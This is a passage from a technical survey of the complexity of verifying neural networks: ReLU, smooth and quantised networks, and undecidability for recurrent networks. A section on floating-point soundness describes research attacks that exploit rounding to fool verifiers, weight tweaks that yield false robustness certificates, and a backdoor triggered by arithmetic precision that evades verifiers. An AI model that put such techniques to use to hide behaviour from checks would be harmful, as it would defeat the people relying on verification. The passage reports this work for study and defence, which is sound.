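| Is the output 0 for some input? | NP-complete | 3 | 4 |
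| Is the output at least 1 (encodings) or 1/2 (any input) for every input? | coNP-complete | 3 | 4 |
| Is the smallest output 0, or is it at least (1/8 − η)m? | NP-hard | 3 | 4 |
| How many inputs give output 0? | #P-complete | 3 | Open |
| Do more than half of the inputs give output 0? | PP-complete | 3 | Open |

Someone who tolerates rare faults would want to know what share of inputs is faulty. Counting the faulty inputs exactly is at least as hard as deciding whether any exist, because the count also answers that question. The class #P contains the problems of counting the certificates for an instance of an NP problem, and PP contains the corresponding problems of deciding whether more than half of the candidate certificates are valid.

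The counting and majority results do not carry over to the whole interval because the filter can map different inputs to the same assignment. With two variables, it maps both 5/16 and 1/4 − ε/4 to "true, true". If that assignment satisfies the formula, the output is 0 at both inputs, so counting the zeros counts the assignment twice.

The hardness of approximation follows from Johan Håstad's theorem about 3-SAT. A random assignment satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average, because a clause with three different variables is false in only one of eight cases. Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which no assignment satisfies more than slightly over 7/8 of the clauses. For a network built from 800 clauses, it is therefore NP-hard to distinguish a minimum output of 0 from one of nearly 100. Estimating the minimum to within 40 is also NP-hard, because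 such an estimate would distinguish these two cases. A similar result by Froese and colleagues for the maximum also holds with a single input, but their networks have wide layers.

### Two routes to NP-hardness

Verification is NP-hard with one hidden layer if its width is unlimited, and with four neurons per layer if the depth is unlimited. When width and depth are both bounded, so is the number of ReLU neurons, and verification takes polynomial time. Removing both bounds leaves the problem NP-complete, so unlimited width and unlimited depth do not interact here. Sälzer and Lange prove that verification stays NP-hard even when connections are so sparse that every neuron has at most two nonzero incoming weights.

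The one-layer reduction needs an input for every variable, while the deep construction needs only one input in total. *Iterated Narrow Networks* concludes that verification gets harder with depth and not with width, which is right for networks with few inputs but not for those with many.

In a network with one input and four neurons per layer, the neurons in each layer cut an interval into at most five pieces, so $h$ layers produce at most $5^h$ pieces. Ten layers produce fewer than ten million, which a computer can check one by one. For a hundred layers, the bound is about $10^{70}$.

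## Networks with smooth activations

Many networks use activation functions without corners. The sigmoid, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The hyperbolic tangent is a rescaled and shifted sigmoid, $\tanh(x) = 2\sigma(2x) - 1$. GELU, which is common in transformers, multiplies $x$ by the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$, and its graph looks like a ReLU with a rounded corner. The verification query stays the same, but for sigmoid networks nobody knows whether any algorithm can always answer it.

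### Why the ReLU argument fails

The proof that the ReLU query is in NP guesses a linear piece for every neuron and then solves a linear program. The sigmoid is not linear on any interval, so there is no finite list of pieces to guess from. A sigmoid neuron with weighted sum t and output y contributes the constraint

$$y\,(1 + e^t) = e^t,$$

which multiplies unknowns and contains an exponential.

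The bad input can't serve as the certificate either, because checking it requires running the network. Even σ(1) = e/(1 + e) is transcendental, meaning it is not a root of any nonzero polynomial with integer coefficients. A computer can calculate it to any number of digits, but digits don't always show which of two numbers is larger. Wurm (2024) points out in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* that with such activations it might be impossible to determine which of a classifier's outputs is the largest.

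The smooth counterpart of the absolute-value network computes σ(x) + σ(−x), which equals 1 for every x. Suppose that outputs of 1 or more are unsafe. Calculating the output to fifty digits shows only that it is extremely close to 1, so it could still be slightly below 1 and therefore safe. A line of algebra proves that the output is exactly 1, but for larger networks, no known method is guaranteed to find such an identity or rule it out.

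The query is still NP-hard. Wurm (2023), in *Complexity of Reachability Problems in Neural Networks*, proves this for every non-linear activation that is continuous on some interval, if the network may also contain identity neurons. The proof uses the activation's curvature to test whether an input is Boolean. For the sigmoid, one such test is

$$g(x) = \sigma(x) + \sigma(1-x) - \sigma(0) - \sigma(1).$$

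Between 0 and 1, g is zero only at the two ends, and it reaches about 0.014 in the middle. To encode a 3-SAT formula, each variable gets an input between 0 and 1, and the input specification requires the three literals of each clause to add up to at least 1. The output specification requires g to be zero for every variable. This encoding needs only one hidden layer of sigmoids.

### The existential theory of the reals

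Some smooth activations make the exact query harder than this, unless two complexity classes that theorists believe are different are equal. The existential theory of the reals is the problem of deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities with integer coefficients has a solution in real numbers. The class ∃ℝ contains every problem that reduces to this one in polynomial time. ∃ℝ includes NP, and John Canny proved that PSPACE includes ∃ℝ, so every problem in ∃ℝ is decidable.

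The activation x² leads straight to this class, because squares give products:

$$xy = \tfrac12\left[(x+y)^2 - x^2 - y^2\right].$$

A query with squaring neurons and linear inequalities can express any polynomial system. Wurm proves that deciding the query is ∃ℝ-complete for every non-linear polynomial activation. Short certificates are hard to find because the constraint x² = 2 has no rational solution, and n successive squarings turn 2 into a number with about $2^n$ binary digits. This does not prove that the problem is outside NP, since a short certificate of another form could exist.

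Verification remains in ∃ℝ for a non-polynomial activation if polynomial equations and inequalities with rational coefficients describe the activation's graph. Such activations are called semi-algebraic. For example, y = x/√(1 + x²) holds exactly when y²(1 + x²) = x² and xy ≥ 0.

The exponential function has no such description, but it turns sums into products, since $e^{a+b} = e^a e^b$. Wurm uses this to show that the query is ∃ℝ-hard for the exponential function and for ELU, which is linear for positive inputs and exponential for negative ones. The query is also ∃ℝ-hard for the Gaussian $e^{-x^2}$ and the arctangent. These are only lower bounds, so the problems could be much harder. For the sigmoid, Wurm proves that the query is NP-hard and leaves open whether it is ∃ℝ-hard.

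### The exponential function problem

Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers built from addition, multiplication, comparison, logical connectives and the quantifiers "for all" and "there is". His algorithm was extremely slow, and Bollig notes that later ones take doubly exponential time. Tarski also asked whether a decision algorithm still exists if the statements may also contain $e^x$. This question, known as Tarski's exponential function problem, has been open since the 1950s.

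Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) prove in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* that an algorithm can verify all networks whose activations can be ReLU, sigmoid, tanh or NLReLU if and only if Tarski's exponential function problem has a positive answer. NLReLU is a less common function equal to ln(1 + relu(x)).

For one direction, we translate the query into a statement about real numbers that involves exponentials, replacing each sigmoid with the constraint given earlier and treating tanh and NLReLU similarly.

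In the other direction, a verifier has to decide statements about exponentials even though the query can only combine neurons linearly. Isac and colleagues first obtain the logarithm. For x between 0 and 1, the query introduces unknowns a and b and requires σ(a) = x and tanh(b) = x. Then

$$a - 2b + \mathrm{NLReLU}(x) = \ln x.$$

At x = 0.5, for example, a is 0, 2b is about 1.099 and the last term is about 0.405, which gives −0.693, the logarithm of 0.5. For x above 1, NLReLU(x − 1) alone equals ln x. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the query can now express multiplication. It can also express the function exp(1/(1 + x²)). Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie had shown that deciding statements with this function is enough to solve Tarski's whole problem. They had also shown that an algorithm can rewrite each such statement using only "there is", as in a verification query.

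This second direction, from a verifier to a solution of Tarski's problem, needs NLReLU. For networks with only ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, the theorem shows only that a positive answer to Tarski's problem would give a verifier, so verification could be decidable for them even if the answer is negative.

Macintyre and Wilkie gave a conditional answer in the 1990s: the theory of the reals with exponentiation is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true. D'Aquino and Eterović (2026), in *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel*, state the conjecture as follows. If the complex numbers $z_1, \dots, z_n$ are linearly independent over the rationals, then

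$$\mathrm{tr.deg}_{\mathbb{Q}}\ \mathbb{Q}(z_1, \dots, z_n, e^{z_1}, \dots, e^{z_n}) \ge n.$$

In other words, at least n of these 2n numbers satisfy no polynomial equation with rational coefficients among themselves. Roughly, if the conjecture is true, the only equalities between expressions with exponentials are those that follow from the ordinary laws of algebra.

If the two numbers are 1 and πi, the conjecture implies that no such equation connects e and π. Mathematicians were far from able to prove this when nLab's *Schanuel's conjecture* was last revised, in July 2024, since even the irrationality of e + π was then unknown. D'Aquino and Eterović still treated the conjecture as an unproved assumption in November 2026.

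*On the elementary theory of the real exponential field* (Berarducci and Gallinaro, 2026) shows that, if the conjecture is true, every true statement about the reals with exponentiation follows from a simple list of axioms. These describe an ordered field with an exponential function that is its own derivative, in which every non-empty set that is definable by a formula and bounded above has a least upper bound. A program can therefore decide a statement by listing all proofs from these axioms until it finds one for the statement or its negation. The real numbers satisfy the axioms whether or not the conjecture is true, so any answer the program gives is correct. The conjecture only guarantees that the program stops, and the search has no useful time bound.

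The theorem covers sigmoid and tanh but not GELU, whose formula contains the integral of $e^{-t^2/2}$.

Isac and colleagues report an earlier proof that verifying sigmoid networks with one hidden layer is decidable, without relying on the conjecture. Substituting z = $e^x$ turns the neuron σ(2x), for example, into z²/(1 + z²), and the condition x ≤ 1 into z ≤ e. The query then consists of polynomial constraints in which e appears only as a constant (or a root of e, if the weights are fractions). Since e is not a root of any nonzero polynomial with integer coefficients, a program can settle every comparison involving it by computing enough digits. A second hidden layer produces terms such as $e^{z/(1+z)}$, so the substitution no longer works.

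### Allowing a tolerance

All these obstacles come from deciding whether an output exactly meets a bound. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez and colleagues avoid this by using δ-robust verification. The verifier receives an ordinary query and a positive rational number δ. It must answer "yes" if some allowed input gives an output within distance δ of the bad set, and "no" if every allowed input gives an output more than 2δ away. Either answer is acceptable in all other cases, which makes this a promise problem.

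Take a network that computes σ(x) for inputs from 0 to 1, and let the outputs from 0.75 to 1 be bad. The largest output is σ(1), about 0.731, so the exact answer is "no". The required answer depends on δ:

| δ | "Yes" required if the largest output is at least | "No" required if it is below | Answer for σ(1) ≈ 0.731 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.745 | 0.74 | No |
| 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.73 | Either |
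| 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.71 | Yes |

The "yes" in the last row is a false alarm, because the network's outputs come close to the bad set without reaching it. A "no" guarantees that every output stays more than δ away from the bad set.

Bournez and colleagues prove that δ-robust verification is NP-complete for networks with six neurons per hidden layer. The activation has to meet three conditions:

1. It is continuous and not a polynomial.
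2. At some point it is continuously differentiable with a non-zero slope.
3. A program can compute it to any number of digits in polynomial time, along with a Lipschitz constant on each bounded interval. This is a number L such that changing the input by some amount changes the output by at most L times as much.

The theorem applies to sigmoid, tanh, GELU, ELU, arctangent and ReLU, but not to softmax, which attention uses to turn several scores into weights.

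The proof of membership in NP again uses an input as the certificate, now with a limited number of digits. The checker computes the output with an error of at most δ/4 and accepts if the computed output is within 3δ/2 of the bad set. If the true distance is at most δ, the computed distance is at most 5δ/4, so the checker accepts. If the true distance is more than 2δ, the computed distance is more than 7δ/4, so it rejects. Rounding errors can grow by a factor of L in every layer, but the checker can compensate by using polynomially many extra digits.

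For hardness, Bournez and colleagues imitate their width-4 ReLU networks. Those networks can be arranged so that each layer updates just one of four stored numbers. In the smooth version, four neurons carry the stored numbers forward and two more approximate the ReLU. A smooth neuron can pass on a number almost unchanged because a smooth curve looks straight from close up. With the sigmoid, for instance,

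$$\frac{4}{h}\left(\sigma(hx) - \tfrac12\right) \approx x$$

when h is small. For h = 0.1 and x = 1 it gives 0.9992.

For wide networks, the Boolean test g is enough to show that the problem stays hard when a tolerance is allowed. Between 1/3 and 2/3, g is above 0.012. If δ is 0.005, an input in that range puts the output more than 2δ from the required value of zero. The remaining inputs are below 1/3 or above 2/3, and rounding them to 0 and 1 gives a satisfying assignment, because three literals below 1/3 cannot add up to 1. The problem is therefore hard even when δ is fixed.

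Verification with a tolerance was known to be NP-complete before the width-6 theorem. Isac and colleagues cite an earlier result, for all Lipschitz-continuous activations, on deciding whether a single output can be at least 0, within a tolerance ε. They extend it by showing how to turn any combination of linear conditions, joined by "and", "or" and "not", into a threshold on a single output. For example, −relu(−a) − relu(−b) is at least 0 exactly when a and b both are. The new network's size grows only in proportion to the combined size of the original network and the specification. But the tolerance then applies to the new output, and it isn't obvious how large an error that permits in the original outputs. The width-6 theorem instead uses distance from the original bad set, and it shows that the problem is hard even for narrow networks.

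### Activation or exactness

| Activation | Exact query | Query with a tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Sigmoid, tanh | NP-hard; decidable if Schanuel's conjecture holds | NP-complete |
| GELU | NP-hard | NP-complete |
| ELU, Gaussian, arctangent | ∃ℝ-hard | NP-complete |
| Non-linear polynomials | ∃ℝ-complete | Not covered by the width-6 theorem |

Exact verification of ReLU networks is in NP, because a solvable linear program always has a solution with polynomially many digits. Verification of networks with smooth activations is also in NP when the query has a tolerance. The problem seems to leave NP only when smooth activations are combined with exact queries. That would be an interaction between the two features, but nobody has proved it, since NP could equal ∃ℝ.

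Exact real arithmetic can cause this difficulty even without a nonlinear activation. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) studies networks whose weights are uncertain, for instance because of a memory fault. Two identity neurons in a row with unknown weights v and w turn the input 1 into vw, so the query again contains products of unknowns. Verification is then ∃ℝ-complete, even if every neuron computes the identity and each weight can vary only within a narrow range. Verifying the same networks with known weights takes polynomial time. The weights are also unknown in training. *Complexity of Neural Network Training and ETR* (Hankala, Hannula and colleagues, 2023) shows that training with sigmoids is equivalent to the existential theory of the reals with the exponential function added. With sine activations, training is undecidable.

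For fixed weights and a bounded input set, two searches run in parallel settle all but borderline cases. The first repeats the robust query, halving δ each time. If the network is safe, its outputs keep some positive distance from the bad set, and once 2δ is smaller than that distance the verifier must answer "no", which proves safety. The second search tries rational inputs and eventually finds a bad one if some output lies strictly inside the bad set. Both searches run forever only when the outputs touch the edge of the bad set without going inside, as σ(x) + σ(−x) does when outputs of 1 or more are bad. If exact verification of sigmoid networks is undecidable, it is because of these borderline cases, which hardware could not reproduce reliably anyway because it rounds every value. In all other cases the procedure stops, but how small δ must become is not known in advance.

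## Quantised feedforward networks

The theorems for ReLU and sigmoid networks assume exact arithmetic, but a chip rounds almost every value, so it computes a slightly different function. One can verify the exact network and hope that the difference is harmless, or verify the rounded network itself. Verifying the rounded network is NP-complete for linear specifications and realistic number formats, as is verifying an exact ReLU network. A result that seemed to contradict this applies to numbers with exponentially many bits.

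### Fixed-point and floating-point numbers

A fixed-point format with b bits, f of them after the binary point, contains the multiples of $2^{-f}$ from $-2^{b-1-f}$ to $2^{b-1-f} - 2^{-f}$. With b = 4 and f = 2, these are the multiples of 0.25 from −2 to 1.75. In this format, 0.3 rounds to 0.25. The sum 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 is too large, so the result is 1.75 if the hardware saturates and −1.5 if it wraps around.

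A floating-point number has the form

$$\pm\left(1 + \frac{k}{2^p}\right) \cdot 2^E,$$

with p bits for k and a separate group of bits for the exponent E. The range is much wider, but the gaps between neighbouring numbers grow with their size. In the standard 32-bit format p is 23, so just above $2^{24}$ only the even numbers exist. Adding 1 to $2^{24}$ therefore gives $2^{24}$ again, and $(2^{24} + 1) - 2^{24}$ is 0, whereas $(2^{24} - 2^{24}) + 1$ is 1.

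In floating-point arithmetic, the result of a sum can depend on the order of additions, which varies with the hardware, the library and the batch size. Fixed-point arithmetic has the same problem if it saturates. With signed 8-bit integers, whose maximum is 127, (100 + 100) − 100 gives 27, while 100 + (100 − 100) gives 100.

Rounding can also break a property that holds in exact arithmetic. The SoftSign activation, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x grows. But Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, show that in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x ≈ 15.000003.

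### Proofs that fail on the deployed network

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used such errors to attack MIPVerify, a complete verifier. They darkened a test image until MIPVerify could only just verify it as robust. The network then gave two classes almost equal scores on some image within the allowed distance of the darkened one. They changed this nearby image by tiny random amounts, around $10^{-7}$ per pixel, until rounding errors changed the predicted label. They tried this on 64 images with five implementations of the same network layers, and it worked in 82 of the 320 cases.

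A verifier can issue false certificates even if, unlike MIPVerify's solver, it does no rounding. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports false certificates from a formally verified certifier that computes with exact fractions. For three ordinarily trained 32-bit networks, though, the counterexamples involved perturbations between about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ and $2 \times 10^{-6}$. At the usual perturbation sizes, from 0.141 to 0.3, a search found no counterexample to any test image's certificate.

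An attacker who controls the weights can do much more. Murray added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and cancelled the effect in the next layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but in floating point, adding such a large number rounds away the last digits of the small signal. The network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 images. The search refuted 24 of those certificates. For a similar attack on a network trained on colour photographs, it refuted 370 (7.9%).

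In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) hid a backdoor in a network that turns on or off depending on the arithmetic precision. One neuron computes $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$, which is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic, and its output controls the backdoor. The same network had 98.11% accuracy at one precision and 0.11% at the other, and none of the verifiers they tested detected the backdoor. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic is therefore poor evidence about a network from an untrusted supplier, though it is good evidence about an ordinarily trained network that satisfies the property with some margin.

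One remedy is to verify the program code, including its floating-point operations. Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verifiers on 912 examples, and on average the tools gave the correct verdict for 11% and a wrong one for 3%. A second remedy is to bound the rounding error and require that much extra margin, as Murray does in a new certifier. Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, compute bounds of this kind for networks with few bits per value. Jia and Rinard suggested a third remedy, which is to deploy a quantised network whose results do not depend on the implementation and to verify exactly that network.

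### The PSPACE-hardness result

Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, asked how hard this last task is. In their networks, every value is an integer with a fixed number of bits. A neuron computes a weighted sum, shifts it right by a fixed number of bits (dividing it by a power of two and dropping the remainder), and clamps the result between zero and a maximum.

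They also switched to bit-vector specifications, which treat each output as a row of bits. These specifications can combine rows position by position with "and", "or" and "not", test whether two rows are equal, and join such tests into larger formulas. For example, they can require an output to be even by requiring its last bit to be 0, which no list of linear inequalities can do.

Henzinger and colleagues prove that verification with these specifications is PSPACE-hard. They start from quantified Boolean formulas, such as "for every X there is a Y such that, for every Z, Y differs from X or Z is true". Deciding whether such a formula is true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. X and Z can take four combinations of values, and each gets a column:

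| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Y differs from X, or Z | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the reduction, each row is a single four-bit number. The network produces the rows for X and Z as constants. The row for Y comes from an input, so choosing this input amounts to choosing a strategy for Y. Since Y may depend on X but not on Z, the network reads only the first two bits of the input and repeats them. The specification then evaluates the formula in all columns at once and requires the result to be a row of ones.

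If k variables are universally quantified, each row has $2^k$ bits. The reduction is still fast because writing the width $2^k$ in binary takes only k + 1 digits.

Satisfiability of the bit-vector formulas alone is in NP, so Henzinger and colleagues attributed the extra difficulty to the quantised networks. They suggested that this difficulty partly explained why verifiers for quantised networks handled much smaller networks than verifiers for exact ones. Their theorem came to be seen as showing that quantisation makes verification harder.

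### Separating the specification from the bit width

Alsmann and colleagues dispute that reading. They point out that the comparison with exact networks changes the specification language as well as the arithmetic. They also distinguish two ways of specifying the bit width. It can be built into the network, whose weights are then already stored in the final format, or supplied separately as a binary number, as when someone receives a trained network with fractional weights and is told to run it at a certain width.

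| | Linear specification | Bit-vector specification |
|---|---|---|
| Width built into the network | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Width supplied separately, in binary | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete for fixed-point, and for floating-point with a constant exponent width |

The result in the upper row has a simple proof. A bad input is its own certificate, because each of its numbers has no more bits than a single weight. A checker can run the network, including rounding and overflow, and evaluate the specification in polynomial time, whichever of the two languages it is written in. The proof for exact ReLU networks is harder because it needs activation patterns or a theorem about linear programs to guarantee a short certificate.

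Low precision alone does not make verification easy, because the reduction from 3-SAT still works. Its gadgets contain only the constants 0, 1/2 and 1. The gadget that combines all the clauses adds up many numbers, so it needs more bits as the formula grows. If the output specification checks each clause separately instead, no value exceeds 3, and four bits are enough to represent the multiples of 1/2 from −4 to 3.5.

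In binarised networks, every weight and activation is either +1 or −1. Verification remains NP-hard if neurons may leave out some connections, because a neuron can then compute a clause of three literals. It outputs +1 when their sum exceeds −2, and the sum is −3 only when all three are false. A practical advantage of using one bit is that each neuron only compares a count with a threshold, so a verifier can translate the whole network into a Boolean formula and give it to a standard solver. The answer is exact for the deployed network because there is no rounding to model. Henzinger and colleagues note that verifiers of this kind handled networks of decent size, but that few people use binarised networks.

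No hardware supports numbers with exponentially many bits. The upper row is the relevant one for networks that run with 8, 16 or 32 bits.

### Checking very long numbers digit by digit

When the width is specified separately, an input can be exponentially longer than the query, so it no longer serves as a short certificate. Alsmann and colleagues avoid storing the input by using a method that resembles multiplication on paper, which works from the last digit to the first and keeps only a carry.

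To check that y = 3x, for example, a program reads the binary digits of x and y together, from right to left. If x is 101 (five), the first step computes 3 × 1 = 3, which is 11 in binary, so the last digit of y must be 1 and the carry is 1. The second step computes 3 × 0 + 1 = 1, so the next digit must be 1 and the carry is 0. Continuing this way shows that y must be 1111 (fifteen). The carry never exceeds 2, however long the numbers are.

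For a whole network, the program guesses the next digit of every input and output, checks these digits against the carries, and then forgets them. It has to remember four things:

- the carries of all neurons
- its position, as a binary number
- a guess about how each neuron rounds
- a guess about whether each ReLU is on, because the sign is the last digit to arrive

It evaluates the bit-vector formula in the same way, one position at a time. In the proof, this is a finite automaton with exponentially many states, each of which has a short description. An algorithm can decide whether such an automaton accepts at least one input using polynomial memory.

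Floating-point addition does not fit this pattern because it first has to align the exponents. To add $1.01 \times 2^0$ and $1.1 \times 2^{1000}$, where 1.01 and 1.1 are in binary, one shifts the smaller number by a thousand places. A program that reads both numbers in parallel has to store all the digits in between, and there can be exponentially many. The table includes the case of constant exponent width because the shift is then bounded. This case covers, for example, formats that all have 8 exponent bits but differ in precision.

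For general floating-point formats, Alsmann and colleagues leave the complexity between PSPACE and NEXP. The lower bound comes from Henzinger and colleagues. The upper bound holds because a program can guess the whole exponentially long input and run the network on it in exponential time.

### What raises the complexity

In the table given by Alsmann and colleagues, the complexity increases only when the specifications change from linear to bit-vector and the width is also supplied separately. The problem remains NP-complete if only the specifications change, as the upper row shows, or if the width is supplied separately but the specification is linear. These results show an interaction between the two changes, so they do not support the paper's conclusion that the increase is due to the richer specification language and not to quantisation.

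The network contributes something too. Fröhlich, Kovásznai and Biere, in *More on the Complexity of Quantifier-Free Fixed-Size Bit-Vector Logics with Binary Encoding*, study bit-vector formulas without any network, with widths written in binary. They find three levels:

| Operations besides equality | Satisfiability |
|---|---|
| Position by position only | NP-complete |
| Also shifts by one place | PSPACE-complete |
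| Also shifts by any constant | NEXP-complete |

At the first level, the bit positions never influence one another. A satisfying assignment can therefore be cut down to a few positions by keeping, for each equation that must fail, one position where it does, so the enormous width makes no difference. Shifts connect the positions. In a verification query, the network supplies the shifts, since doubling or halving a number moves all its digits by one place. The formula checks every position, and there are exponentially many of them because the width is written in binary.

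These levels also settle the exact complexity of the problem studied by Henzinger and colleagues, who had proved only that it is PSPACE-hard and in NEXP. A neuron in their networks can shift by any constant written in binary, so a query can express every formula at the third level. Their version of the problem is therefore NEXP-complete, which is provably harder than NP-complete.

Other kinds of quantised network have further sources of difficulty, such as unlimited sequence length in recurrent networks and transformers, or graph structure in the networks studied in *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete* (2025).

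### Gaps in the proofs for a separate width

The results in the lower row of the two-by-two table are less firmly established than those in the upper row. For linear specifications, Alsmann and colleagues round the weights to the given width, guess an input and run the network. They assume that the rounding takes polynomial time, but a query of a few dozen symbols can require rounding 1/3 to a million binary places, which produces about a million digits. In the bit-vector case, they avoid this problem by computing individual digits of the weights on demand.

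The proof also needs a short input. It relies on the theorem that every solvable linear program has a solution of polynomial size, but that theorem concerns exact fractions. If the input specification is x = 1/3, the exact solution is short, but the quantised query requires the rounded value, 0.010101… in binary, whose digits fill the entire width. A shorter description of such inputs might make the argument work, but the proof does not give one. The problem is known to be NP-hard and in NEXP. If it is harder than NP, the binary width would raise the complexity even without bit-vector specifications, and the increase would not be a pure interaction.

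Weights such as 1/3 also cause trouble in the bit-vector case. The carries stay small when the weights have few binary digits, like 3 or 1/4, but not when a weight fills the whole width. Take a fixed-point format with four places after the point, which rounds 1/3 to 5/16. For x = 7, two layers can compute

$$7 - 3 \cdot \left(\tfrac{5}{16} \cdot 7\right) = \tfrac{7}{16},$$

which is 7 shifted by four places. In general, if w is 1/3 rounded to f places, f is even and x is a whole number, then x − 3wx equals $x/2^f$, with no rounding error. The network has shifted x by f places, and f can be exponentially large.

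Halving x shifts its binary digits by one place, so a specification can compare each digit with its neighbour and with the digit f places away. These comparisons are enough to describe a grid with f columns, written row after row. Deciding whether tiles with matching edges can fill an exponentially large grid is a standard NEXP-complete problem. The fixed-point problem therefore appears to be NEXP-complete when weights can be arbitrary fractions, and the PSPACE bound seems to hold only when the weights have few binary digits.

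## Recurrent networks

A recurrent network applies one block of layers again and again to a state, a list of numbers that it carries from step to step. In the more common form, the block also reads a new input at each step, such as the next word of a text. The small network that replaces its state h with |h + x| for each new symbol x is of this kind. In the other form, the only input is the starting state, and every step applies the same feedforward network N:

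$$x_{k+1} = N(x_k).$$

Repetition adds no weights, but it removes the limit on how long a network can compute. In exact arithmetic this makes verification undecidable.

### Simulating a Turing machine

Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved in the 1990s that recurrent networks can simulate every Turing machine. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, moving its head one cell at a time. The network can represent the tape as two stacks, one for the cells to the left of the head and one for the rest, each with the cell nearest the head on top. It can store each stack as a single number, using the same base-4 code that narrow networks use for truth assignments. To move the head to the right, the network moves the top digit of the right stack to the left one.

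*Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (Chen, Gilroy and colleagues, 2017) reports that 886 hidden neurons are enough to simulate any Turing machine, one machine step per network step. Siegelmann and Sontag used an activation that clips values to the range from 0 to 1. Two ReLU neurons can do the same clipping, since relu(v) − relu(v − 1) equals the clipped value of v.

In this construction, the network first stores its whole input in the state and then runs for as long as the machine needs. A language model doesn't have this extra time, because it stops after the last word.

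### Undecidable questions about language models

Chen and colleagues show that the extra time isn't necessary. Their networks read one token at a time and predict a probability for each possible next token, including an end marker. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities predicted for its tokens and the end marker. If the only token besides the end marker is a, each a carries no information but gives the network another step of computing time.

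Chen and colleagues prove that it is undecidable whether two recurrent networks assign the same probabilities to all strings. For any Turing machine, they build a network that simulates one machine step per letter, starting from an empty tape. While the machine runs, the network assigns probability 1/2 to another letter a and 1/2 to the end marker. At the step when the machine halts, the end marker's probability rises to e/(1 + e), about 0.73. If the machine never halts, a string of n letters has probability $2^{-(n+1)}$, as in a trivial network that always predicts 1/2. Deciding whether these two networks are equivalent would therefore decide whether the machine halts. It is also undecidable whether a smaller network could replace a given one, because a network whose machine never halts can be replaced by the trivial one, which needs no hidden neurons.

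Similar constructions apply to two more questions. The first is whether a network is consistent, meaning that the probabilities of all finite strings add up to 1. A network can be inconsistent because it may never produce the end marker, and Chen and colleagues show that training a two-layer network can converge to an inconsistent one. The second is whether any string has a probability above a given bound c. In their construction, every string has a probability below 0.12 if the machine never halts, and some string has a probability of at least 0.25 if it does.

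If the network is known to be consistent, the second question becomes decidable. A program can go through the strings, adding up their probabilities, until it finds a string with probability above c or the total exceeds 1 − c, at which point no remaining string can have probability above c. But no computable function of the network's size bounds the length of the most probable string, so no such function bounds the search time either. If the question is restricted to strings of polynomial length, it is NP-complete.

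Equivalence matters when verifying a simpler model in place of the network. In *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020) query a recurrent classifier to learn a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states. They check the automaton against the requirement and compare it with the network on random strings. A fault they confirm on the network is certain, but a clean result is only statistical evidence based on the strings they sampled.

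In *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) prove that equivalence between a recurrent ReLU language model and a probabilistic automaton is undecidable, even if the automaton has only one state. Checking equivalence only on strings up to a given length is EXP-hard when the length is written in binary.

### A proof with dominoes

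Satisfiability is also undecidable for classifiers. Bollig proves this by reduction from Post's correspondence problem, rather than by having the network simulate a Turing machine. In this problem, each domino has a string of bits on its top half and on its bottom half. The task is to lay dominoes in a row, using each any number of times, so that the joined top strings match the joined bottom strings. No algorithm can decide for every set of dominoes whether such a row exists.

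The network reads a row of dominoes and keeps the two strings as binary fractions p and q, with the most recent bit first. Both start at 0. Here are the updates for a set of two dominoes:

| Domino | Top | Bottom | New p | New q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 101 | 10 | 5/8 + p/8 | 1/4 + q/4 |
| B | 1 | 11 | 1/2 + p/2 | 3/4 + q/4 |

After A, p is 5/8 and q is 1/4. After B, both are 13/16, so the row AB solves the puzzle. In binary, 13/16 is 0.1101, and the digits after the point are 1011 backwards. Bollig first recodes the dominoes so that every string begins with 1, because otherwise the strings 1 and 01 would give the same fraction.

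To apply the right update, the network needs a switch. Let $x_A$ be 1 if the current domino is A and 0 otherwise, and let s be the new value that A would produce, which lies between 0 and 1. The neuron

$$\mathrm{relu}(s + x_A - 1)$$

gives s if the domino is A and 0 if it isn't. Adding such neurons for all dominoes gives the new p, and likewise the new q.

At the end, r = (p + 1 − q)/2 equals 1/2 exactly when p = q. If acceptance means reaching or exceeding a threshold, one can use r(1 − r), which reaches its maximum of 1/4 only at r = 1/2. A ReLU layer can't multiply two numbers directly, but in Bollig's proof r is the probability that a probabilistic automaton accepts. When two such automata run side by side, the probability that both accept is the product of their acceptance probabilities, so the network can obtain the product by tracking these probabilities.

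Every update at least halves the distance between two states, so the first dominoes are encoded only in later and later digits of p and q, and the proof relies on all of those digits.

### Limiting the number of steps

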